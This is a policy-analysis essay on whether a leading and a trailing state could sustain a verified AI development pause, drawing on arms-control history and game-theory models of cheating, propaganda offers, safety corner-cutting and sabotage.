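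Negotiators of the INF Treaty found a way to check compliance while limiting what inspectors could learn. The United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time because it did not want Soviet inspectors near its own stealth technology. Its later proposal gave inspectors access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile coming out was of a banned type without revealing the details of the others. A device that measured how much training a data center was doing, but revealed nothing about the models, would allow a similar check for AI.

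### Two treaties without inspectors

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to keep three tons of capital ships, the largest warships, for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. The treaty had no inspections because it didn't need them. Battleships were enormous and took years to build in open shipyards, so the British Admiralty expected to hear fairly soon if a rival started one. The United States opposed inspections partly because they might reveal too much to Japan about American defenses in the Philippines.

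The Washington treaty and the London treaty that followed held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, although the powers went on building other arms. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving, and was free of the limits from the end of 1936. Coe and Vaynman attribute its departure to political changes in Japan. Even if the other powers had known exactly what the Japanese delegates wanted in 1922, they would have learned little about the government twelve years later.

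Japan's withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty fits the commitment problem only partly, because Japan had not caught up when it left. It left because it would no longer accept a lower limit on its fleet than Britain and the United States had. But the bargain had lasted for more than a decade, and the notice period and the slow pace of shipbuilding gave Britain and the United States years to respond.

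The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, failed much sooner. It banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons program, partly in institutes that passed as civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted to the program only in 1992. The same government that signed the treaty broke it, without waiting for its position to improve.

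The United States raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980 but stayed in the treaty. This supports a complaint from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank skeptical of arms control, that Washington is slow to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The United States lost little by staying in, because it had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not want them back. The leader in an AI pause, however, would lose a great deal by staying in if the laggard was secretly catching up.

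The largest AI training runs are hard to hide, as battleships were, because they need data centers that satellites can see. Research into better training methods needs only people and a modest number of chips, and it looks much like permitted work, so it is easier to hide, like research on germ weapons.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for the United States and China to pause AI development together is Plan A, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his team of forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, let AI advance slowly, pause it at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume development in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the project's *AI 2040*.

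Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan as calling for a "verified slowdown". Both sides would have to declare their computing capacity and make their research public. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

Plan A puts each side's newest computers on territory the other can reach. A side that breaks the deal risks losing those computers, so the plan does not rely on good faith. Fearon mentions a similar remedy for the commitment problem, in which a rising state gives away or limits some of its new strength so that its rival has less to fear.

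Some readers of the announcement doubted that counting chips would be enough. If someone discovered a far more efficient way to train AI, both governments could run secret programs on so few chips that inspectors wouldn't notice they were missing. The pause would then be vulnerable to secret violations, as the Biological Weapons Convention is. Plan A tries to slow research into more efficient training, but one of the critics wanted it to also restrict what researchers may tell each other.

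### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Japan's rivals had years to respond, and Gan estimates how long an AI leader would have. In his model, the laggard makes progress by doing its own research and by picking up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. The laggard has more to pick up when the gap is wider.

Suppose the laggard is 30 points behind and gains 5 points a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from diffusion. It is therefore six months behind. If the leader stops, the laggard does not catch up in six months, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. When the gap is down to 15 points, diffusion brings only 2 points a month. The formula for the catch-up time is

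T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the laggard's own research at the start. Here δ is 4/30 and u is 4, so the laggard needs about 12 months.

In Gan's full model, a laggard that starts six months behind also catches up in 12 months. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 percent of the laggard's progress at the start. A leader can therefore gain time by keeping its methods secret. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months, compared with 13.3 months for halving the growth of the laggard's research capacity.

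If both sides pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every year. At those rates, a laggard that attempts a breakout, meaning a secret advance, will catch up faster the later it starts.

| Month of the pause in which the laggard starts cheating | Months it needs to catch up |
| --- | --- |
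| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

By month 24 the laggard has four times the research capacity it started with, but the time it would need to cheat successfully falls only by about half, because diffusion has not sped up. Inspections that take up to ten months to catch a cheat are fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

### When inspections cost more than the pause is worth

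Gan then asks how long the two countries would be willing to pay for enough inspection to prevent cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if they race. If one breaks out while the other keeps waiting, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, its rival restarts and the cheater gets 1, as in a race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the same as the payoff from keeping the pause.

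The faster a cheater can catch up, the more inspection it takes to reach 32 percent. Each country will pay at most 1.5 for inspection, because that is how much more it gains from a pause than from a race. At the price Gan chose, 1.5 buys enough inspection only if a cheater needs at least 6.89 months to catch up, a threshold he calls the critical window. The catch-up time drops below this threshold at month 18.9, and after that the two countries would rather race than pay for inspections that work.

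One way to make the deal last longer would be for the laggard to commit to doing as much safety research as the leader, which inspectors would also check. In Gan's illustration, this lowers the risk of a catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent. That makes the pause worth more to both sides, shrinks the critical window to 5.44 months, and allows the deal to last until month 25.5.

The other is cheaper inspection. If inspection cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and the deal could last until month 31.8. Gan's calculation stops there because his pause ends after 36 months, and a laggard that started cheating any later would not catch up before then. If inspection cost twice as much, the two sides would never agree to a pause. This cost covers only the resources spent on inspection. It would be higher if it included the military secrets that inspectors might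 expose, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan assumed most of the numbers behind these dates. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the 81 percent share for diffusion is the value that makes the model fit them, not a measurement. Gan chose the payoffs and the burden of inspection, and says that no evidence guides how much a country values survival or control. He also fixed the time the laggard would have to respond to a breakout by the leader at 12 months, and other values change the date a lot.

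| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 18.9 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The laggard's time to answer a breakout also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The leader expects 60 percent of control after a race, not 50 | 2.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41 percent of the laggard's progress, not 81 | 2.5 |
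| The laggard has equal computing power and copies nothing | Never |

The row on control after a race is especially worrying, because a leader would normally expect to get more than half of that control. The laggard then gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, much as in Roussel and colleagues' model. The row on restarting also matters if the National Institute for Public Policy is right that Washington is slow.

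Great danger gives both states a strong reason to pause, but it also weakens the leader's threat to restart the race if the laggard cheats. Gan's example uses milder risks than the scenario it draws on, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At that level of danger, a leader that caught the laggard cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race. The laggard knows this, so inspections do not deter it. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and the deal can then last only until month 10.4.

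A 32 percent chance of getting caught also leaves the cheater a 68 percent chance of success. To catch nine cheaters out of ten in time, the leader would need about six times as much inspection, far more than either country would pay for in the example.

However, a successful breakout may do less harm than the payoffs suggest. Suppose the laggard cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the whole 36 months. The laggard overtakes the leader's frozen models, but then it has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and in month 39.6 still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A breakout is therefore much more dangerous to a leader that fears what a rival could do with a temporary lead, for example in hacking, than to one that cares only about finishing first.

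The exact dates therefore deserve little weight, but the downward trend seems sound as long as computing power keeps growing. The trend is a problem for Plan A, whose 60-month pause is almost twice as long as the best case above. The comparison is rough, because Gan's example starts from a less advanced level of AI. But by 2035 six years of slow progress and public research could have brought China almost level with the United States, and Gan finds that near equals have less time to respond. Between exact equals, the pause can last until month 12.4 if a cheater needs a lead worth twelve months of full-speed progress, but it never holds if six months' worth is enough.

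Plan A's defenders could reply that Gan leaves out how computers within the other side's reach would make cheating less attractive. The two governments could also limit how much computing power they add during the pause. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop falling if research capacity stopped growing.

### Restraint that nobody enforces

All of this assumes that a state will want to race once it has caught up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that have drawn level can instead advance no faster than safety research does, even without a treaty or inspectors, because going faster would put their own profits at risk.

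Suppose profits grow by 4 percent a year if both firms race, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. Keeping to the pace of safety research then lowers each firm's profit growth by 2 percentage points a year. If racing brings a constant yearly risk of disaster above 2 percent, both firms are better off going slowly together. This is only a minimum condition for restraint, which also requires that neither firm can gain by moving ahead while the other holds back.

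Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, the firms always race. When it is high, only restraint is stable. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patience make restraint more likely, but a race is still possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as a racing firm. If the laggard catches up when both firms' AI is already far beyond the safe level, they keep racing.

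Fudenberg and Koh differ from Fearon and Powell over how much a party gains by getting ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that gets ahead earns somewhat more, and its rival can still respond. If a short lead in AI would let one state dominate the other for good, as in the gunslinger case, the temptation to break away would be much greater and restraint would need enforcement. A leader that thinks AI will bring large but ordinary advantages has more reason to expect a laggard to keep the bargain after catching up.

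Secrecy makes restraint harder in either case. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new model until they release it. The longer a firm can hide a model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival notices, and the more tempting it is to break away. AI companies already keep their strongest models private for a time, so a laggard that has caught up with the leader's public models may still suspect that it is behind.

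## Offers made for propaganda or delay

A laggard can also propose a deal that it hopes the leader will refuse, because it would gain from publicity about the refusal and lose from the deal. The insincere laggard in Kydd's game, by contrast, wants the leader to accept so that it can cheat.

Nogee (1960) argued in *The diplomacy of disarmament* that the American and Soviet governments both made offers of this kind after 1945. Each plan contained proposals with wide popular appeal and at least one, which Nogee called the "joker", that the other side could not possibly accept. When the other side rejected the plan, the proposer could accuse it of opposing disarmament altogether. Nogee and John Spanier also discussed this tactic in their 1962 book, *The Politics of Disarmament: A Study in Soviet-American Gamesmanship*.

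Jokers explain why the two sides could seem to move closer for years without agreeing. A government could safely concede one point as long as another clause, often a new one, still made the package impossible to sign. However, Nogee allowed that some jokers may have been bargaining points and others may have come from unsettled disputes inside the government that made the offer. So a clause that the leader cannot accept does not prove that the laggard wants a refusal.

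Suppose a trailing rival makes an offer it hopes the leader will refuse. A refusal would bring the rival publicity worth 2 units, while a deal would leave it 10 units worse off. If the leader accepts with probability q, the rival's expected gain is 2(1 − q) − 10q, or 2 − 12q, so the bluff is worth making if q is below one in six. The rival can keep q low by including a joker, a term it expects the leader to reject. A leader's reputation for refusing every offer also keeps q low, which makes bluffing safe.

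Besides shifting the blame, a refusal can divide the leader from allies and voters who liked the offer. An offer can also gain the rival time, but only if the leader holds back during the talks. A leader that keeps training its models loses little even if the rival never means to sign, but it could lose months if it postpones a training run as a gesture.

### The Tsar's peace conference

On August 24, 1898, the Russian foreign minister, Count Muraviev, told the ambassadors in St. Petersburg that Tsar Nicholas II wanted an international conference to stop the growth of armaments. Best writes in *Peace conferences and the century of total war* that peace campaigners were delighted, but ministers in other capitals immediately asked what Russia stood to gain.

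Russia badly wanted to avoid paying for new artillery. France had secretly developed a field gun that stayed in position after each shot, and its prototypes could fire up to 22 rounds a minute, compared with one for Russia's guns. According to Stevenson (2018), in *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914*, the Russian war minister, Aleksey Kuropatkin, estimated that faster guns would cost Russia 130 million roubles and its rival Austria-Hungary 100 million. Russia was already spending heavily on its navy and in East Asia, and was finding it harder to borrow. Kuropatkin proposed that Russia and Austria-Hungary agree to put off new artillery for ten years and ban field guns that fired more than three rounds a minute.

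Kuropatkin's plan was self-interested but serious, since it set a definite limit and would have saved Russia and Austria a lot of money. Muraviev objected that it would leave both countries behind the other powers, and that Germany would not want its Austrian ally to sign. He thought limits on soldiers and budgets would be easier to check, and they might also favor Russia, which had a large standing army. His ministry hoped that a peaceful image would help Russia expand in East Asia. The proposed private pact therefore became a vague public appeal, issued as a circular. The circular, translated in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*, called ending the arms buildup "the supreme duty of every modern State".

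Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, notes that Russia wanted to freeze armaments without reducing them or upsetting the balance of power. But in the summer of the Tsar's appeal, his war ministry decided to buy quick-firing guns, and the agenda Russia circulated in January 1899 left those guns out.

The conference met at The Hague that May and agreed on no limits to the size or cost of armed forces. Germany's delegates became notorious for opposing such limits in public, while the Austro-Hungarian, British, American and French delegates privately agreed with them. A proposer can therefore shift blame without a joker (a term included to make the other side refuse), because the blame falls on whoever objects publicly. The conference still made real progress, according to Best, on arbitration and the laws of war, including a pledge not to use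 projectiles that spread poison gas.

### Banning the bomb first

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have put the world's atomic facilities under international ownership and punished countries that broke the rules, without letting any great power veto the punishment. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban the production and use of atomic weapons first and settle inspection later.

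In Nogee's view, the lack of inspection was the "joker" in the Soviet plan, the feature that made it unacceptable to the other side. The United States would have had to give up its bombs with no assurance that the Soviet Union was not secretly building one, and the Kremlin knew that Washington would never agree. The Soviet government could therefore support a popular goal without making the sacrifices needed to reach it. Soviet delegates also gave much the same long, hostile speeches to every UN body, whatever its task, which suggests that the other delegates were not their main audience.

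The Soviet Union could hardly accept the American plan. It would have had to give up the research it needed to build a bomb, while the Americans would always have known how to build one. Nogee identifies the clause on the veto as the American "joker", a condition the other side could not accept. The earlier Acheson-Lilienthal version of the plan did not contain the clause, and enforcement did not depend on it, because the UN Charter already allowed countries to act in self-defense. The clause may have been a bargaining point, but the United States never offered to drop it. Nogee also wonders whether Congress would have approved the plan if the Soviet Union had accepted it.

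A government can be sincere about a goal and still propose terms that its rival will reject. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, but the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) counts it as one of only two times when American leaders seriously considered abolishing nuclear weapons.

Much of the dispute was about who would take the first risk. If the Baruch Plan had broken down halfway, the Soviet Union would have lost years of research while the United States still knew how to make bombs. A similar breakdown of the Soviet plan might have left the United States without its bombs while a secret Soviet program continued. An AI laggard that proposes to ban the most powerful models now and work out inspections later is asking the leader to take the first risk. The leader shifts that risk to the laggard if it demands full access to the laggard's data centers before it limits anything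 itself.

The UN commission on atomic energy argued over these plans until May 1948, when it reported an impasse. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year. It gained little time from the talks, though, because the United States kept building bombs during them.

### The Soviet offer of May 10, 1955

By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs. The Americans were well ahead in nuclear weapons, and the Soviets had the larger army. Along with Britain, France and Canada, they were negotiating behind closed doors in a UN subcommittee.

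The Soviet position on disarmament shifted repeatedly between September 1954 and May 1955 (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965, *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*). In September, the Soviet Union dropped its demand for an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons and agreed to negotiate from a British and French plan. In February, it again called for the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks. American officials called that proposal completely unacceptable and a repeat of earlier ones (Papers Past, *Soviet Arms Plan "Unacceptable"*). The Soviet Union returned to the British and French plan in March, and on May 10 it accepted much of what the West had been asking for.

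| Issue | Western position | Earlier Soviet position | Soviet position on May 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Troops | Ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 for Britain and France | A one-third cut for all five | Western ceilings |
| Nuclear weapons | Eliminate them late in the process, after most cuts in other forces | Eliminate them halfway through | Western timing |
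| Inspection body | One body with growing powers | A temporary body, then a permanent one | One body |
| Start of each new stage | When inspectors report that the last one is complete | On fixed dates | On fixed dates |
| Inspectors' access | Whatever they need to do their job | Only sites listed as subject to control | Only sites listed as subject to control |

The change on troops was important because a one-third cut would have left the larger Soviet army permanently superior. The Soviet Union also made the unusual admission that countries could hide nuclear weapons from international inspectors and did not trust each other enough to open all their industry to inspection. It suggested starting with posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to warn of a surprise attack. It also became the first great power to propose a ban on nuclear tests.

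The French negotiator, Jules Moch, said of the Soviet plan that "the whole thing looks too good to be true". His American colleague, James Wadsworth, was pleased that the Soviet Union had largely accepted Western ideas. But the plan allowed only a year for each stage, left many details to a later world conference, and referred violations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. It also required countries to close their military bases abroad. Nogee considers that demand the "joker", the term the West could not accept, because it would have meant dissolving NATO and its Asian counterpart, SEATO.

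In July the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, presented a revised proposal that dropped the clause on bases and the two-year timetable. But it added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 troops for smaller powers, at a time when NATO was planning a West German army of 500,000. The Soviet Union probably cared about this limit for its own sake, because it had been at war with Germany ten years earlier and had obvious reasons to want a small German army. The limit could also have been a new clause meant to make the West refuse, replacing the old one.

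### Washington backs away from its own terms

On May 18 the Western governments adjourned the subcommittee's talks until after a summit in Geneva, over Soviet objections. On May 26 Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, recommended to the National Security Council that the United States stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that Eisenhower largely agreed that such a ban had little chance of removing the danger. He also worried that if the Russians learned of the new thinking, they would treat it as a starting point and press for more concessions.

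At Geneva in July, the Western leaders did not mention the positions they had defended that spring. Eisenhower instead proposed "Open Skies," under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange military blueprints and photograph each other's territory from the air. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats Open Skies as a failed attempt at great-power cooperation. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told Eisenhower at the buffet that the plan was impractical and mainly a propaganda move, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955).

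On September 6 Stassen announced a "reservation" on everything the United States had proposed before the summit. The United States thus no longer stood by terms the Soviet Union had just largely accepted. Western delegates said they needed more research on inspection and cited the difficulties the Soviet Union had admitted in May.

*Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 1990) concludes from declassified American documents that the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms by May 1955, but that the United States did not want a treaty. It therefore describes the situation as Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In Deadlock, at least one side prefers both sides racing to both sides stopping. For example, a leader might value racing alone at 4, both sides racing at 3, both sides stopping at 2 and stopping alone at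 1. Perfect inspections would not help, because this leader would not want the deal even if both sides kept it.

Evangelista also doubts that misperception explains the failure, and puts more weight on political pressure for arms within each country. If he is right, correcting Dulles's harsh image of the Soviet Union would not have been enough to prevent it. His evidence includes a June 1955 memorandum from the secretary of defense. The Reagan administration refused to release much of it in 1982, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in 1989.

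Other historians who have worked in the British and American archives deny that the two sides ever came close to agreement. They agree with Evangelista that the West was reluctant to commit itself to real disarmament, but conclude from this that the similarity between the two sides' texts is misleading. British officials had planned their own concessions early in 1955 as a test of Soviet sincerity. Soviet motives are also in doubt, because Khrushchev told his party's Central Committee in July that the May proposals gave the Soviet Union a chance to take the initiative, though a government that wanted a treaty could have said the same thing. Nobody can know whether the Soviet Union would have signed, because the Western governments never tried to conclude an agreement.

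The United States had a good reason to hesitate. If both countries could hide bombs, a treaty to eliminate them would reward whichever one cheated. But Western governments had been warning about hidden stockpiles for years, including when they made the proposals that the Soviet Union accepted. They should have decided whether they could accept that risk before making those proposals.

Backing away also did political damage. Hansard (1955), the record of debates in the British Parliament, shows the MP William Warbey asking the government to deny reports that it had changed its policy now that agreement was in sight. In December, after the UN General Assembly backed Open Skies by 56 votes to 7, *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)* urged Stassen to lift the reservation. Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the UN, called it clumsy and damaging and thought the United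 States could get the same results without it. He thought Open Skies had won so much support partly because the resolution also mentioned other countries' ideas, in wording that was "harmless and brought us many votes". The leading power, like its rival, was trying to win over other countries.

Both sides moved further from the May terms in 1956. The United States rejected the ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million troops and asked for 2.5 million. In remarks published by the United Nations (1956), a Western delegate complained that the Soviet Union had dropped its own link between nuclear and conventional disarmament.

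### Telling a real offer from a show

Governments often have several motives at once, so finding a selfish one does little to show whether an offer is serious. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that policymakers have pursued disarmament, stability and advantage in the same negotiations, including those that produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The leader needs to know whether the laggard would sign and carry out the deal, even if it also enjoys the publicity. Four features of an offer can help the leader judge this, though the cases show that each can mislead.

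| | Russia, 1898–99 | Soviet Union, 1946 | Soviet Union, 1955 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Detail on inspection** | Little | Left until after the ban | Warning posts, but limited access |
| **Private delivery** | Considered, then dropped for a public appeal | No | Yes, though the record would later become public |
| **Readiness to amend** | Yes, but the offer became vaguer | Little until 1954 | Yes, but with a new condition |
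| **Response to a yes** | Dropped artillery before the talks began | Never tested | Never tested |

Detailed plans for inspection suggest that a government has thought about what would follow if the other side agreed. But a government can also demand inspection because it expects the other side to refuse. In June 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to let an international commission put control posts on its territory to supervise a nuclear test ban. The United States then said it would agree only if the production of nuclear material for weapons also stopped under inspection, a condition it knew the Soviet Union would resist. Stassen's plans for carrying out Open Skies could have required 20,000 to 30,000 ground observers, far more than Lodge had expected. A leader that wants thousands of inspectors in the laggard's data centers may need them to catch cheating, or it may be hoping for a refusal.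 Conversely, an honest account of what inspectors would miss can make an offer look weaker, as the Soviet admission about hidden weapons shows.

An offer made in private is less likely to be for show, because it has no audience. Kuropatkin's private plan, for example, was much more specific than the public appeal that replaced it. But governments can have good reasons to speak publicly, such as winning support abroad or making it harder to back out later, so the leading power cannot dismiss an initiative like China's new AI organization just because it is public. Private talks can also fail. Stassen told his Soviet counterpart in a 1957 memorandum, *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation*, that he had authority to meet other countries' positions halfway, but that year's negotiations ended without a treaty.

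A rival's willingness to amend its offer is easy to overrate, because it can drop one term designed to be unacceptable and add another. In 1956 the Soviet Union said it would accept the new American ceiling of 2.5 million troops, but only as part of a larger deal that banned the use of nuclear weapons. In April 1957 it accepted the figure again and asked for a second cut to 1.5 million. The leader should judge an offer by whether it could sign the terms that remain, not by the number of concessions. It should also keep reassessing the rival's position, since a judgment of the Soviet position made in February 1955 would have been out of date by May.

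The laggard's response to a yes is the best evidence of the four. As with a costly signal, a laggard that doesn't want the deal takes a risk by making an offer the leader might accept. But to get this evidence, the leader has to be willing to go through with the deal, and it did not accept the laggard's main proposal in any of the three cases. A slow or awkward response is also hard to interpret. The laggard may have been bluffing, or its officials may never have agreed on an answer because they didn't expect to need one. The American response in 1955 looked like a bluffer's, although Stassen was also working on a replacement that he thought would be safer.

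A government that makes an offer without expecting the other side to accept it sometimes ends up negotiating seriously. After the Soviet Union accepted control posts, the United States faced growing pressure over nuclear tests. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, just after finishing one series and just before an American series began. The timing was clearly meant to embarrass Washington. But that summer, experts from both sides met to study how to detect secret tests, and Nogee considers their conference an unqualified success. Early in 1959 the United States officially dropped its condition about nuclear material, and by January 1960 the two sides were arguing over the details of an inspection system.

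## When refusing an offer leaves the leader worse off

Turning down an offer can leave the leader worse off than it was before the offer, because the laggard may respond by moving faster, taking more risks or giving power to different people. A leader that ignores these reactions when it estimates what will happen without a deal will refuse too often.

### A smaller lead and worse terms

A leader that refuses an offer now may have less to bargain with later. In the earlier example, a race was worth 60 to the leader and 20 to the laggard, and would destroy another 20. A deal to avoid the race and split that 20 evenly gave them 70 and 30. Suppose the leader refuses this deal, the gap narrows over the next year, and a race is then worth 45 to the leader and 35 to the laggard. The same even split now gives them 55 and 45, which is 15 less for the leader than the deal it refused.

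Refusing leads to worse terms later only if the leader is losing ground, because a leader that is pulling away gets better terms by waiting. The early deal also has to last. If the laggard would reopen it as soon as it caught up, the leader would end up with 55 anyway. Signing early is therefore worth 15 times the probability that the deal holds. A leader that expects to gain 6 from another year at full speed should sign only if that probability is above 40 percent.

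Delay can also make both sides less willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, a paper they wrote before their work on pacing, consider what happens if the danger from AI persists after development stops. A firm then compares the profit from advancing with the extra danger that advancing would add. It stops if its profits would grow more slowly than

(yearly rise in the risk) / (interest rate + present risk)

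Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent, and racing adds 5 percentage points to the yearly risk of disaster and raises yearly profits by 20 percent. If the present risk is 5 percent, then by the formula racing must raise profits by more than 50 percent to be worthwhile, so the firm stops. If the present risk is 35 percent, the threshold falls to 12.5 percent, so the firm keeps racing. It already expects to lose so much that the added risk hardly matters, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect. If the leader refuses an offer while AI is fairly safe, the same offer may therefore appeal to neither side once AI is dangerous.

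In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, a leader already past the safe level sometimes does best to delay briefly, racing a little further before it pauses and lets the follower catch up.

### Cutting corners on safety

A laggard that cannot get a deal may try to catch up by skipping safety work. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. A disaster would hurt both states. Whether the laggard deploys early depends on how close it is to the leader and how adversarial the two are.

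A laggard that is fairly close behind uses the risky technology if the rivalry is very hostile. If it is far behind, or the rivalry is only moderate, it uses the technology only if it catches up.

An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose deploying early carries a 20 percent chance of disaster. The laggard values a disaster at −20, winning at 10, and losing at 5 in a moderate rivalry or −5 in a very hostile one, where it expects the winner to treat it badly. If it waits, it is certain to lose. If it deploys early and avoids a disaster, it wins half the time from close behind but only one time in ten from far behind. A state level with its rival wins half the time if it waits and three times in four if it deploys early.

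| Position | Rivalry | Value of waiting | Value of deploying early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close behind | Very hostile | −5 | −2 |
| Far behind | Very hostile | −5 | −6.8 |
| Close behind | Moderate | 5 | 2 |
| Level | Very hostile | 2.5 | 1 |

A state deploys early only when it is close behind a very hostile rival. Once it catches up, it has a fair chance of winning without taking that risk, so it waits. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that in a very hostile rivalry, the shared risk falls if a capable laggard catches up.

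In Stafford and colleagues' model, letting the laggard catch up can remove its reason to gamble. This weakens one argument against an equal cap, which is that evenly matched teams take the fewest precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The leader's decision therefore depends partly on whether its rival is desperate enough to gamble or only behind.

A refusal is most likely to lead to corner-cutting on safety if it convinces a capable rival that the leader intends to dominate it. It is hard to say whether China is such a rival. Its best models are only months behind, which might make cutting corners to catch up look worthwhile, but its shortage of chips could make it too weak for that gamble to succeed.

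Refusing to share safety research may do less harm than it seems, because safer technology can encourage a state to deploy sooner. In the table, the laggard in a moderate rivalry waits. If shared research cut the chance of disaster from 20 to 5 percent, the laggard would get about 6.1 from deploying early, compared with 5 from waiting. It would then deploy, raising the actual risk from zero to 5 percent. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and find that it can weaken or even reverse the benefit of safety measures when the rivals are not already deploying the riskiest technologies.

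There is little direct evidence on whether falling behind makes people reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more right away, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

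Participants who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from an exploratory analysis run after the data failed to support the preregistered predictions. The effect of position was barely significant in one version of that analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The effect also depended on what participants had done in the previous round.

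Participants responded more consistently to their opponents' behavior. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option if the opponent had just done so (p = 0.001 and 0.002 in the same two versions). If governments behave similarly, a leader that refuses a deal and then visibly takes safety risks may do more to provoke its rival than one that refuses and stays careful. But the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both sides.

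The leader may cut corners too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. It also predicts that racing would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. A leader that refuses a deal because it trusts its own precautions should therefore ask whether it would keep them if its lead began to shrink.

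### Sabotage

A laggard that expects to lose the race could also attack the leader's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would respond with preventive sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals' methods could range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers.

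In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. They think stabilizing measures could turn the impulse to attack into a working system of deterrence, in which each side holds back because it expects the other to strike otherwise.

A refusal matters in this argument because it can change what the laggard expects to happen without sabotage. Suppose the laggard would lose 100 if the leader came to dominate it, sabotage would prevent this 30 percent of the time, and the laggard would lose 20 from the leader's retaliation. If p is the chance of domination without sabotage, sabotage reduces the laggard's expected loss from domination by 30p. This exceeds the loss from retaliation when p is above two thirds. A refusal that raised the laggard's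 estimate of p from 50 to 80 percent would therefore lead to sabotage that a deal might have prevented.

The laggard is likely to attack the leader only if it thinks the leader is close to a decisive advantage. It must also be able to do serious damage and fear losing more than it fears retaliation. A country that expects to do well in second place has little reason to take the risk.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a serious objection to relying on sabotage for deterrence. Better surveillance and stronger defenses could make AI projects very hard to sabotage covertly or by cyberattack. Deterrence would then rest only on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A leader that refuses every deal and succeeds in protecting its data centers from hackers may therefore leave a frightened rival with only two options, accepting defeat or starting a war.

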